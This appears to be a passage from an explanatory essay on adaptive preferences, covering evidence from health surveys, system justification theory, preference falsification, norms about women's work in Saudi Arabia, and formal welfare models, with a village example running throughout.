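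Baber's reply does not solve the problem in the village, where S wins although every woman prefers R. Her argument concerns which options people rank highest, but a planner who adds up utilities also needs to know how strongly people prefer one option to another. The reply also relies on what people would want if they knew about the alternatives. The women in Andhra Pradesh did not think they were malnourished, so a planner who collected only their stated preferences might have heard little about food.

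In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns reviews the work of the philosopher Serene Khader, who warns of three errors outsiders can make. They can easily give a psychological explanation for behaviour that results from a lack of options. They may misread a trade-off, as when a woman gives up one part of her wellbeing to protect another. They may also fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class.

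Khader's own definition is narrower than Elster's in one respect, because it refers to how well a person's life is going. She calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and if we do not think they would have formed it in better conditions. Jayamma's preference for unequal pay over no work fails the last condition, since she might well have it anywhere. In harder cases, observers need to know what someone would have wanted after a different life, so they again lack a baseline.

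### What people say about their health

Researchers can rarely check whether people understate their deprivation. Health is an exception because doctors can examine the people surveyed.

One of Sen's best-known examples came from a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did. Sen inferred that widows, who had a very low position in Bengali society, had learned to think their ailments weren't worth reporting. The answers alone can't establish this, because the widows might have been healthier or less willing to complain to a stranger, and some may not have answered for themselves. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, note that in almost all such surveys one household member may answer for another.

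Sen later compared whole Indian states in *Health* (2002), a short *BMJ* article. Kerala had the highest literacy in India, a life expectancy of about 74 years, and by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar had terrible schools and medical services, low life expectancy, and one of the lowest rates of reported illness. Across the states, people reported more illness where life expectancy was higher, almost without exception. Americans reported even more illness than Keralites, disease by disease. A planner who trusted these reports would have to conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of these places and the United States the least healthy.

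Sen's explanation was that people with more schooling and access to better clinics are better at recognising treatable conditions that others consider a normal part of life. He made an exception for pain, because a person who doesn't feel pain isn't in pain.

Srinivasan and colleagues found in national surveys from 1953–54 to 2014 that reported illness stayed well above average in Kerala, Tamil Nadu and West Bengal, and well below it in Bihar, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh. These rankings held even though the survey office changed its definition of illness. The early surveys counted people who had been confined to bed or unable to carry on their normal activities, while later ones counted any departure from a person's usual wellbeing. That the rankings were similar under the early definition slightly weakens Sen's argument, because people can tell without medical knowledge that they are confined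 to bed.

In three national Indian surveys from 1995 to 2004, people with no education reported more illness than educated people, the opposite of what we would expect if disadvantaged people failed to perceive their illnesses. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), who analysed the surveys in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, found that the odds of reporting any illness were 1.49 times as high for people with no education as for more educated people. People with no education were also about 2.5 times as likely as those with post-secondary education to report having been sick in the previous 15 days. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the analysis on data from 2014 and also found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness.

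Some measures of advantage give a different result. In an earlier study of Kerala that Srinivasan and colleagues review, people in the highest-spending households were 41 per cent more likely to report an illness than those in the lowest-spending ones. This fits Sen's explanation, but it might also reflect better access to doctors, and illness can raise a household's spending.

Sen's comparison of states and the comparison of individuals can both be right. The invented figures below describe two states where people without schooling report more illness than their educated neighbours.

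| | Share of people without schooling | Illness reported by people without schooling | Illness reported by people with schooling | Illness reported in the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with good clinics | 10% | 30% | 20% | 21% |
| State with poor clinics | 60% | 12% | 8% | 10.4% |

The state with good clinics reports twice as much illness although far more of its people have been to school. This could happen if people judged their health by the standards of those around them, or if clinics told everyone in a state about treatable diseases. Chen and Mahal (2010) offer some support for this in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*. Using a survey that recorded both objective signs of disability and illness and people's own ratings of their health, they found that region generally had a significant effect on how older women perceived their health. Sen may therefore have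 been right that a whole society influences how its members see their health, but wrong about how far a lack of schooling hides illness within that society.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested the direction of the difference, not its size. If people without schooling were actually three times as likely to be ill but only one and a half times as likely to report it, their answers would correctly show that they are ill more often and still hide much of their disadvantage. Detecting this requires medical tests. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared survey answers with diagnostic tests of the same people and found that the answers substantially understated hypertension and lung disease.

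However, hypertension often has no symptoms, and someone who does not report it usually doesn't know she has it. She hasn't lowered her desires to fit her circumstances, and a doctor could correct her answer by measuring her blood pressure. Sen also attributes the low figures in Bihar mostly to lack of knowledge. The health dispute is therefore largely about what people believe about their health, and these surveys do not measure how much they want to be well.

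Mistaken beliefs can still protect an existing distribution of resources. A government that sent doctors wherever people reported the most illness would send them to Kerala, which already has better medical services than Bihar. People in Bihar would continue to overlook their own illnesses, and after the next survey the government would again send the doctors elsewhere.

### The pay gap people see and the pay gap they call fair

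People may also adapt to inequality itself. The political scientist Kris-Stella Trump argued that the income differences people consider legitimate depend on the differences they perceive. In some experiments she gave people information about inequality in their country, and in others they received unequal payments. Those who encountered larger differences accepted larger differences as legitimate. She found a similar pattern in survey answers. She linked the effect to a motive to see the existing order as fair.

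If this is right, rising inequality raises the level of inequality that people will accept, though they may still want less than they have. Suppose people in one society believe that chief executives earn 20 times as much as workers and say that 10 times would be fair, while people in a more unequal society believe the figure is 40 and say that 15 would be fair. A planner who followed these preferences would reduce the gap in both societies, but to 10 in the first and only to 15 in the second, so the second would keep some of its extra inequality.

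Rasmus Pedersen and Diana Mutz objected to the way researchers collect such answers. Surveyors commonly ask what a chief executive earns and then what a chief executive should earn. Most people have no exact answer to the second question, so they start from the number they have just given or seen and adjust it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it also happens with quantities unrelated to justice. Pedersen and Mutz showed in experiments that the numbers in such questions influence the pay people describe as ideal. Someone who names a higher fair salary after seeing a higher actual one may be no more tolerant of inequality than before.

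Bowles's test for a change in preferences helps to distinguish adaptation from anchoring. If people have adapted to a larger gap, they should also be less willing to support higher taxes on top incomes, or to back a strike over pay, when nobody has shown them any figures. If they have only anchored on a number, the effect should appear only in their answers to the questionnaire. Trump's experiments with unequal payments are harder to explain as a quirk of the wording, since people had experienced the inequality as well as read about it. But they still had to judge amounts of money soon after seeing other amounts, so anchoring could have affected their answers.

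A planner who used such answers to set a pay target would get a conservative result under either explanation. If the existing gap serves as an anchor, people will state a fair gap closer to it than they otherwise would, even though their preferences have not changed. Asking about fair pay before mentioning actual pay would reduce this bias, but would not eliminate it among people who already have a rough idea of what executives earn.

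### How far people adapt

Education offers some of the more direct evidence that past deprivation affects whether people take an option open to them. In her LibreTexts chapter, Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain that year. Burchardt found that among sixteen-year-olds who were able to continue in full-time education, whether they did so depended strongly on earlier deprivation and experience of inequality. Their broader aspirations also reflected their social and economic background.

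If these teenagers really could have stayed at school, their preferences were still adapted to a constraint that had gone. Opening schools to everyone by law would then not be enough to reveal what they would have wanted after a better childhood. But Khader's warning about hidden constraints also applies here. A sixteen-year-old whose family needs her wages can legally stay at school and still have a good reason to leave. Burchardt considered the pattern unjust, and it may be unjust on either explanation, but a planner would offer encouragement if the teenagers' preferences had adapted and money if their families needed their wages.

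The gap between girls' and boys' ambitions was narrower in Indian villages with women leaders, which suggests that lowered aspirations can also recover. But these girls were not yet settled adults when the change came, so their mothers might have taken longer to respond.

The development scholar David Clark concluded in 2009 that the evidence from poor countries gave only "limited support" to the claim that deprived people adapt to their circumstances, and that it was often hard to interpret. Robeyns accepts that adaptation is real but advises researchers to look for other explanations before concluding that someone has adapted. It is similarly unclear whether disabled people who say they are satisfied with their lives have lowered their standards or simply have good lives.

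None of this evidence measures how much strength a preference has lost. Burchardt's data record choices about school, the Indian surveys record reports of illness, and Trump's experiments record opinions about pay. For the village to keep S, adaptation would have to remove about two-thirds of the strength of the women's objection to the bar. To find out whether adaptation is strong enough to change a ranking, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after a reform how much they would give up for it, measured in something whose value to them the reform had not changed.

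## Sincere and insincere support for the existing order

The example so far assumes that everyone in the village answers honestly. In a real village that bars women from working, a woman who answers +1 might mean it, or she might feel +2 and say +1 because her husband's family will hear about her answer. The planner sees +1 in both cases. If all 60 women mean +1, S stays, but if they all privately feel +2, the true total is +40, and a secret survey would be enough to replace S.

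Researchers have argued for decades about whether people whom a social order disadvantages really accept it or only act as if they do.

### Power over what people want

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that the most effective way to keep people in their place is to prevent them from having grievances. A powerful group can do this by shaping what people notice and want until they "accept their role in the existing order of things". Lukes called this the third dimension of power and argued that his colleagues had overlooked it. Robert Dahl had studied power by looking at who won open disputes over city policy. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had added that a powerful group can keep a complaint off the agenda, so that nobody votes on it. Both approaches look for people with a grievance, so they miss cases where power has prevented one.

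Lukes relied on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated it. The company did not need to campaign against controls, because for years hardly anyone proposed them. Lukes assumed that people would rather not be poisoned, and took their silence as a sign of the company's power.

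But the silence does not show what the people of Gary wanted. They may have hated the smoke and kept quiet because they expected to lose or feared for their jobs. In that case the company had kept their grievance off the agenda but had not prevented them from having it. Lukes accepted that Crenson's study was a borderline case.

Like Mill, Lukes needed some sign of what people would otherwise have wanted. He suggested watching what people do when power over them weakens, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968. He also discussed the Indian caste system, in which many people at the bottom tried to raise their standing by adopting upper-caste customs, or converted to religions that promised equality. Such behaviour is good evidence that they had not freely chosen their position, but weaker evidence for the third dimension of power, since people who leave as soon as they can may never have accepted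 their position.

### The motive to see the order as fair

In 1994, the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory, which explains sincere support for the existing order without assuming that a powerful group sets out to produce it. They suggested that people want to think well of themselves and their own group, and also want to see their society as fair. These wishes are compatible for people at the top but conflict for people at the bottom, who have to give something up. One way to resolve the conflict is to decide that the order is fair and that they deserve their place in it. This belief may be comforting, because inequality is easier to live with if it seems justified.

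The motive for justifying the system differs from sour grapes. Elster's fox stops wanting the grapes, but someone who justifies the system may want them as much as ever and conclude that they rightly belong to others. A woman in the village could long for a job and still think it right that she is barred from having one. A planner who counts only what the woman wants for herself would record a strong preference for R, but one who follows Manski and also counts her beliefs about fairness would record a weaker preference.

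In 2003, Jost and three colleagues drew a surprising prediction from the theory. If people justify the order to relieve a conflict between their beliefs, those who lose most from it should defend it most, because they have the most conflict to relieve. Jost and his colleagues found several examples in American national surveys. People with low incomes and African Americans were more likely than others to support limits on the right of citizens and journalists to criticise the government. Latinos with low incomes trusted government officials more than Latinos with high incomes did. People with low incomes were also more likely to believe that large differences in pay are necessary to make people work hard. In 2006, P. J. Henry and Andrea Saul reported a similar result from poor areas of Bolivia, where children from low-status groups were more likely than others to think that the government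 met people's needs.

If this pattern were general, it would be a serious problem for a planner who relies on stated preferences, because the people with the best reasons to object to the existing order would be its most loyal supporters.

### Larger samples

The pattern does not seem to be general. Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested it on 151,794 people from two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey. When he averaged the results across years and countries, low-status groups mostly saw the system as less legitimate than high-status groups did, or the difference was practically zero. He also checked whether the predicted effect appeared at particular levels of inequality or civil liberties, and found weak evidence, no evidence, or evidence against it. Any single survey may contain a group that fits the 2003 prediction, so an average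 over many surveys is a better test of a general claim.

Later work supports this. Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, studied 12,788 people in 66 samples from 30 countries. People who placed themselves higher in society saw the system as more legitimate. The researchers examined eight factors that might reverse this relationship, such as self-esteem and belief in social mobility. Some weakened it, but none reversed it.

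The wording of questions can also make people seem more loyal to the existing order than they are. According to *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013), Americans of every status endorsed the system's ideals more as goals than as a defence of how the country works. Low-status people were more likely to notice the gap between these ideals and reality, to be dissatisfied, and to want policies that reduce inequality. A poor man who agrees that hard work should be rewarded may therefore be criticising the economy for not rewarding his own work.

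Defenders of the theory reply that its claim has only ever been that the disadvantaged sometimes support the system most, for example when they depend heavily on it or are not thinking about their own group's interests. This is a fair account of the theory, but it makes the claim harder to test unless researchers specify the conditions in advance.

Another reply is that people justify the particular hierarchy that harms them, and a question about trust in government may not detect this. A New Zealand survey of 6,162 people gives this reply some support. Asian New Zealanders and Pacific Islanders considered relations between ethnic groups fairer than Europeans did, although Europeans had the highest status. But these two groups did not support the political system as a whole more than Europeans did, and Māori supported it least. Many Asian and Pacific families are also recent immigrants, who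 may have considered ethnic relations fairer because they were comparing New Zealand with the country they left.

Mark Rubin, Chuma Owuamalam and other psychologists argue that loyalty to one's own group can explain the same behaviour without a separate motive to defend the system. Members of a poor minority may support a stable order because they hope to rise within it, or because they are proud of the nation. The two camps were still publishing replies to each other in 2023. The answer matters to a planner because support that depends on hopes of rising should weaken when people learn how rarely anyone rises, while support that comes from a need for reassurance might not.

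The argument about entrenchment, however, does not require the disadvantaged to be the order's strongest supporters. Suppose people rate the fairness of their society from 0 to 10. The advantaged give it 7 on average and the disadvantaged give it 5, but the disadvantaged would have given it 3 if they had felt no need to justify it. Brandt's surveys would correctly show that the disadvantaged are less supportive, but would not detect that the need to justify their society had halved the gap. No survey has measured how the disadvantaged would rate their society without that need. The large samples refute the 2003 prediction but leave open whether a weaker form of system justification protects the existing order.

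### Hidden transcripts

The political scientist James Scott thought that writers such as Lukes had mistaken caution for consent. From 1978 to 1980 he did fieldwork in a Malaysian rice-growing village that he called Sedaka, where combine harvesters had recently taken away much of the paid work poor families relied on. Poor villagers were polite to the farmers who hired the machines and rarely challenged them openly, but among themselves they called these farmers stingy. They also worked slowly and stole small amounts of rice, and groups of women quietly tried to avoid planting for these farmers.

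In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott used "public transcript" for what subordinates say in front of the powerful and "hidden transcript" for what they say among themselves. Both sides have reasons to keep up the public transcript, since the powerful want to look accepted and the weak want to avoid punishment. An observer who meets people only in public, or reads only the records that landlords and officials kept, will therefore greatly overestimate how much subordinates consent.

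Scott distinguished two versions of the claim that subordinate people accept their position: a "thick" version, in which they believe the values that justify it, and a "thin" version, in which they believe only that it cannot be changed. He rejected the thick version almost entirely and found the thin one more plausible, though he doubted that either explained much. People who have never seen another social order can still imagine their own reversed, as peasants did in stories and at carnivals.

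He did allow that people may sincerely accept a subordinate position if they expect to hold power one day, or if their superiors isolate and watch them so closely that they can't talk to each other. Both could apply in the village. A young wife who takes orders from her mother-in-law can look forward to giving orders to her own sons' wives. By barring women from paid work, S keeps them in separate households, where they have fewer chances to compare complaints than labourers in a field. S might therefore produce sincere acceptance partly by preventing a hidden transcript from developing.

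In the 2005 second edition of his book, Lukes replied that hidden resistance in some places does not rule out real acceptance in others, or even in the same people. Scott's argument is still a reason to doubt evidence from interviews. Jayamma, the brick worker who told Nussbaum that unequal pay was just the way things were, was talking to a foreign visitor, and might have said something else to the woman working next to her. But a researcher who dismisses every expression of contentment as an act can never be proved wrong. Settling the question requires comparing what people say in public with what they say anonymously.

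### Kuran's thresholds

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's preferences under social pressure. To explain why revolutions often surprise everyone, Kuran (1989) argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. Their silence keeps the opposition looking weak. A government can therefore seem unshakeable and then lose its support after a minor event.

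Kuran's model resembles one that the sociologist Mark Granovetter had developed for riots. Granovetter (1978) assumed that joining a riot becomes safer as it grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of other people who must already be taking part before she joins. In Kuran's version, her threshold depends on how much she dislikes the government, how much it bothers her to pretend, and what she expects to suffer for protesting. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran stressed that people dislike falsifying their preferences. This dislike explains why they stop once it is safe enough.

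Suppose a society has ten people with these thresholds, in per cent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The person with a threshold of 0 protests whatever anyone else does, so 10 per cent of the population is protesting. Everyone else has a threshold of at least 20, so nobody joins. If one of the two people with a threshold of 20 has a humiliating argument with an official and her threshold falls to 10, she joins and brings the protest to 20 per cent. The other person with a threshold of 20 then joins and brings it to 30 per cent, and so on until 90 per cent are protesting and only the person with a threshold of 100 stays at home.

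| Society | Thresholds (per cent) | Share that ends up protesting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| One threshold falls from 20 to 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
| The other threshold of 20 also rises to 30 | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |

The last row differs from the row above by only ten points in one person's threshold, but that is enough to stop the protest at 20 per cent, because nobody is willing to be third.

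Even the original society could have ended up with 90 per cent protesting. If a second person had been caught up in the protest by accident, the share protesting would have reached 20 per cent, and the others would have followed in the same way. The same private preferences can produce either a quiet society or a revolution, and which one a planner observes may depend on chance.

Both figures can be far from private opinion. Suppose the six people with thresholds of 50 or less privately want a new order and the other four prefer the old one, so private opposition is 60 per cent. Before the protest spreads, a planner sees 10 per cent opposition, because five opponents are hiding their views. Afterwards she sees 90 per cent, because three supporters of the old order have joined the winning side. The new government would be wrong to think that nearly everyone had wanted it.

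Kuran applied the model to the fall of communism in *Now out of Never* (1991). He argued that East Europeans, by hiding their dislike of their governments, had misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. He cited a poll taken a few months after the East German revolution, in which 76 per cent of respondents said that it had taken them completely by surprise. Many of these people had presumably known that they themselves disliked the regime, but they had not known how many others did.

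This also helps explain how East Germans could bring down their government but stay attached to a protective state. Their public loyalty to the party may have been largely insincere, while their attachment to a protective state was sincere. If so, the existing order rested on both kinds of support, and the insincere support disappeared much faster.

The model is hard to test on historical cases because nobody can observe thresholds in advance, and after a revolution it is easy to assume that they had whatever pattern the model requires. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* describes a computer simulation of the theory, which required filling in details that Kuran had left open. With some refinements, the simulation produced collapses that were rare but sweeping, as they are in real politics. This result shows that the theory is coherent and plausible, but not that hidden opposition caused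 any particular revolution.

### What Saudi husbands thought of women's work

Experiments in Saudi Arabia provide better evidence, because the researchers measured private opinion before anything changed. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied whether husbands supported women working outside the home. Until 2011, the law required a woman to have her guardian's permission to take a job, and many employers still asked for it afterwards.

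In October 2017 the economists invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew half of the others in his group. The men answered questions anonymously on their phones, and 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63 per cent, and almost three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

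The economists then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among men who had seen the figure, 32.0 per cent chose the service, compared with 23.5 per cent of those who had not. The increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support, although the difference between them and the rest was not statistically significant.

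Three to five months later, the economists reached about three-quarters of the men by phone. The wives of men who had seen the true figure were more likely to have looked for work outside the home.

| According to the husband | Husband had not seen the figure | Husband had seen the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
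| Wife had one | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The difference in employment was too small to distinguish from chance. The husbands also reported these results themselves, and those who remembered the experiment may have wanted to sound modern.

In another experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either making calls from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. It told some of them that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. About 33 per cent of the women told this chose the malls, compared with 18 per cent of the others, and the company's records showed that more of the informed women also turned up.

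Men might have claimed to support women working because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment in their national survey of about 1,500 men. Some men saw a list of policy statements, and others saw the same list plus a statement supporting women working. Both groups reported only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody could tell whether any one man agreed with the added statement. The difference between the groups' average counts gives an estimate of the share of men who agreed with it. That estimate was 80 per cent, very close to the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly.

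This misunderstanding could persist without the husbands lying. In a further survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men misjudged other men's views the most. Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for cases where most people privately hold an opinion but think most others reject it. When a man keeps his wife at home because he expects his neighbours to disapprove, they take this as evidence that he disapproves too.

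In the national survey, only 4 per cent of the husbands had a wife working outside the home. A planner who relied on revealed preferences would have wrongly concluded that almost all of them opposed this. Anonymous stated preferences came much closer to what the men thought.

But the men's support may not have been very strong. A man can agree that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to do so, and even among those who had seen the true figure, two-thirds preferred a $5 gift card to the job service. Some of their wives may not have wanted a job, or may have been content working from home. A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women's work, but found a markedly different pattern on the question of how such work affects the family.

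### What a secret survey can recover

In the village, a similar misunderstanding among the men could be enough to keep S. Suppose the women's +1 is sincere, but the men privately feel −1 and say −2 because each believes the other men expect it. The public total is still −20, but the private total is 60 − 40 = +20. The planner could discover this with an anonymous survey. If she published the result, the men might also stop enforcing a rule that few of them care about as much as they pretend.

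The survey method has to suit the rule for adding up answers. A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view but not how strongly they hold it, so it could not supply the points that the village adds up. To give those points sincerely, the villagers would have to trust that their individual answers were secret.

Honest answers do not always help reformers. In 1968 most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation, so correcting the mistake would have helped reformers. But where people feel pressure to sound egalitarian, a secret survey may reveal more support for an old hierarchy than people admit in public. Better survey methods bring the total closer to private opinion, whether or not that opinion favours reform.

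Secret ballots and list experiments do nothing about sincere support. If the women of the village really feel +1, they will say +1 there too, just as they would to their closest friend. A planner who thinks their upbringing has distorted that answer needs a different remedy, such as public deliberation or a standard of well-being that does not depend on what people want.

False support can also become sincere over time. In a summary of Kuran's work, Living Economics notes that private opinion eventually turns against views that people do not express in public, because someone who has never heard that women should have the same education as men may never think of it. Children who copy other adults, as in Bisin and Verdier's model, can copy only what those adults let them see. Mothers may still tell their daughters the truth at home, as Scott would expect, but if they are too afraid to, a village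 of women who feel +2 and say +1 will raise daughters who feel +1. A secret survey of the mothers would have favored replacing S by 40 points, while a secret survey of the daughters, all answering truthfully, would favor keeping it by 20.

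## Formal models of welfare judgement when preferences change

In the village, order R ranks 20 points below order S if the planner asks people who grew up under S, and 160 points above it if she asks people who grew up under R. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) compares this problem to measuring a table with a ruler whose length depends on the table. Von Weizsäcker suspects that economists assumed fixed preferences for so long because they saw no other way to judge an economy by what its members want. But someone who knows how the ruler changes can still measure with it, and economists have built formal models to find out when preferences that change can still be used to judge welfare.

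### Two ways for a ranking to reverse

A planner comparing two states can consult people whose preferences formed in one and people whose preferences formed in the other. If both groups rank the states the same way, she has no problem. If they disagree, either each group prefers the state in which its preferences formed (the home-favouring pattern) or each prefers the other state (the grass-is-greener pattern).

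The village can produce either pattern, depending on how women's answers change. The men answer −2 throughout.

| | Women who grew up under S | Women who grew up under R | R's lead among people raised under S | R's lead among people raised under R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-favouring | +1 | +4 | −20 | +160 |
| Grass-is-greener | +2 | +1 | +40 | −20 |
| Agreement | +2 | +4 | +40 | +160 |

The top row is the original example, in which the village keeps whichever order it has. In the grass-is-greener row, women who have jobs still prefer R, but less strongly than women who have only imagined having one, perhaps because they still do all the housework. The planner would lift the bar on paid work, then bring it back a generation later, then lift it again. In the bottom row, growing up under S halves the strength of women's objections, but the planner would still choose R.

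So preferences that an institution has shaped may protect it, undermine it or make no difference.

### Gintis's critique

In 1972 the economist Herbert Gintis criticised welfare economics in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. He objected that the economy also influences what people want, while economists usually credited the market when firms supplied those wants at the lowest cost. According to *Herb Gintis on economics and welfare, political economy, and evolution* (2025), he argued that family, schooling and the media shape people's skills, ambitions and tastes, and that parents and teachers prepare children for the economy they expect them to work in.

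If he was right, a good match between what people want and what they get may not be an achievement. Suppose 90 of a town's 100 jobs are on assembly lines, and 90 of its 100 workers want assembly-line jobs. Employers may have designed the jobs to suit the workers, or the workers may have learned to want the jobs they expected to get. The figures would be the same either way, but the employers would deserve credit for meeting people's wishes only in the first case.

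Gintis also made a stronger claim. Economists had proved that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches a Pareto optimal outcome, where nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. He argued that this result fails if the economy shapes preferences. By Albert and Hahnel's account, he thought such a market could settle at many different points, and that a central planning board would have to choose an efficient one.

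### What survives if people choose their tastes

Albert and Hahnel accept Gintis's point about matching but reject his conclusion about efficiency. In their model, a person's satisfaction in period t depends on what she consumes, Q(t), what work she does, L(t), and what kind of person she is by then, C(t):

U(t) = U(C(t); Q(t), L(t))

C(t) covers her personality, skills, knowledge and values, which depend on her consumption and work in earlier periods. Everything she does therefore satisfies her present preferences to some extent and also changes her later ones. A music lesson may be dull today but help her enjoy concerts for the rest of her life. Economists who ignore this later benefit will misjudge the lesson's value, just as they would misjudge a training course's value if they ignored its effect on her wages.

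Albert and Hahnel assume that she foresees all these effects and chooses whatever gives her the most satisfaction over her lifetime. They admit this is unrealistic, but standard theory already assumed perfect knowledge of future prices, and they wanted to change only one assumption at a time.

Albert and Hahnel then prove that the main theorems about competitive markets still hold if the economy has no other flaws. Any market equilibrium is Pareto optimal when judged by people's lifetime well-being, so a planning board would have no inefficient outcomes to rule out. They find this unsurprising in hindsight, because a market that supplies everything people want at cost will also supply whatever they need to develop the tastes they want.

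They caution that the proof that the market settles at all requires consumers to respond smoothly to small changes in price. This is less plausible if tastes develop, because ten music lessons may do nothing for someone's enjoyment of concerts while a hundred transform it. A slight fall in the price of lessons might then make her switch from taking none to taking many.

Albert and Hahnel's result weakens one form of the objection to preference-based welfare judgements, because it means an economy can shape its members' preferences without waste. But it does not help the women in the village, because S is also Pareto optimal, since lifting the bar would make the men worse off. People in their model also choose their own tastes in full knowledge of the consequences, whereas in models of cultural transmission parents and strangers form children's tastes.

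### How overpricing grows

Albert and Hahnel described the economy in their proof as an ideal "marshmallow economy" that yields completely to what people want. They introduced a single flaw, an overcharge on one good, and found that changing preferences make it worse. They did not claim that real markets are free of other flaws.

Their model has four activities, which could be going to concerts, taking music lessons, watching football and playing football. Lessons increase a person's later enjoyment of concerts, and playing football increases her later enjoyment of watching it. Everything sells for what it costs society to provide, except concerts, which cost more. Someone who foresees the overcharge responds in several steps:

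1. She plans to go to fewer concerts because they are expensive.
2. A taste for music is now worth less to her, because she will have fewer chances to use it.
3. She takes fewer lessons and plays more football.
4. By the time she can buy concert tickets, she wants them less than she otherwise would have, so she buys even fewer than the high price alone would lead us to expect.

Albert and Hahnel consider five ways in which she might respond to the overcharge, including keeping her tastes as they were. They show that the response above gives her more satisfaction over her lifetime than any other.

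Suppose the number of concerts she attends each year equals her taste for music, measured as a number, minus 0.8 times the ticket price. A ticket costs society 10, but she pays 15. Without the overcharge, her taste would have stayed at 20 and she would have gone to 12 concerts a year.

| | Taste for music | Concerts at a price of 15 | Shortfall from 12 | Yearly value to her of a price cut to 10 |
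|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before her taste adjusts | 20 | 8 | 4 | 50 |
| After some years | 17 | 5 | 7 | 35 |
| After more years | 15 | 3 | 9 | 25 |

The last column adds what she would save on the concerts she already attends to what she would gain from the extra ones, judged by her taste at the time. The further her attendance falls below 12, the less she seems to gain from a fair price. If removing the overcharge cost society 40 a year for each concertgoer, a planner would approve the change at first but reject it a few years later.

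Albert and Hahnel prove a general version of this result. The gap between what the economy produces and what it would ideally produce is larger than economists would calculate if they assumed fixed preferences. The gap also grows over time, because people have longer to adjust their preferences. People living in the economy find it hard to notice because they no longer care much about what is missing. Albert and Hahnel call the process "self-warping", although each person is acting sensibly, since she would be worse off if she kept craving concerts she couldn't afford.

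They measure the gap in goods rather than satisfaction, so they do not prove that people become steadily unhappier. They also start with an overcharge without explaining where it comes from. The same reasoning should apply in reverse to a subsidy. If a reforming government priced girls' schooling below its true cost, families might develop a taste for it that later made the subsidy look better than it did at first. Foresight therefore strengthens whatever bias an economy has, including one that reformers introduced deliberately.

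A ban works like an extremely high price. A girl in the village who knows she will never be able to take a job has little reason to learn a trade or develop an interest in one, so foresight alone could lower her answer to +1.

### Von Weizsäcker's definition and theorem

The people in Albert and Hahnel's model foresee how their tastes will change. Von Weizsäcker assumes almost the opposite, that people are poor at predicting their future preferences and mostly expect them to stay the same. He asks whether a series of changes, each of which people want when it happens, reliably leads to an improvement.

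His answer depends on a property that he calls "adaptive preferences", although it is different from what Elster and Sen mean by the phrase. To avoid confusion, it needs a name of its own, von Weizsäcker adaptiveness. For any two states x and y, the property requires the following:

*If people whose preferences have adjusted to x prefer y to x, then people whose preferences have adjusted to y also prefer y to x.*

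The same must hold when someone considers y at least as good as x. In von Weizsäcker's example, someone who lives in Berlin but would prefer Paris moves to Paris and still prefers it after settling in. The property rules out Berliners preferring Paris while Parisians prefer Berlin, but it allows each group to prefer its own city. It also allows preferences that never change, so it doesn't imply that anyone has suffered deprivation or given up a desire.

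He then defines an improving sequence as a series of states in which people always prefer the next state to the present one, judging by the preferences they have at that point. If such a sequence could return to its starting point, "improvement" would mean very little, since people could welcome every step and end up exactly where they began. His theorem is that von Weizsäcker adaptiveness prevents this, as long as preferences also meet three technical conditions:

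- **Continuity.** If someone prefers one basket of goods to another, tiny changes in the baskets or in her tastes do not reverse this.
- **Non-satiation.** A basket with more of everything is better.
- **Regularity.** Take all the baskets that someone considers exactly as good as a given basket, and do the same again after her tastes have changed. With two goods, the two sets are either identical or have only the given basket in common.

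With more than two goods, regularity also means that if people can improve from x to z by way of some y, they can also do so by way of a mixture of x and z.

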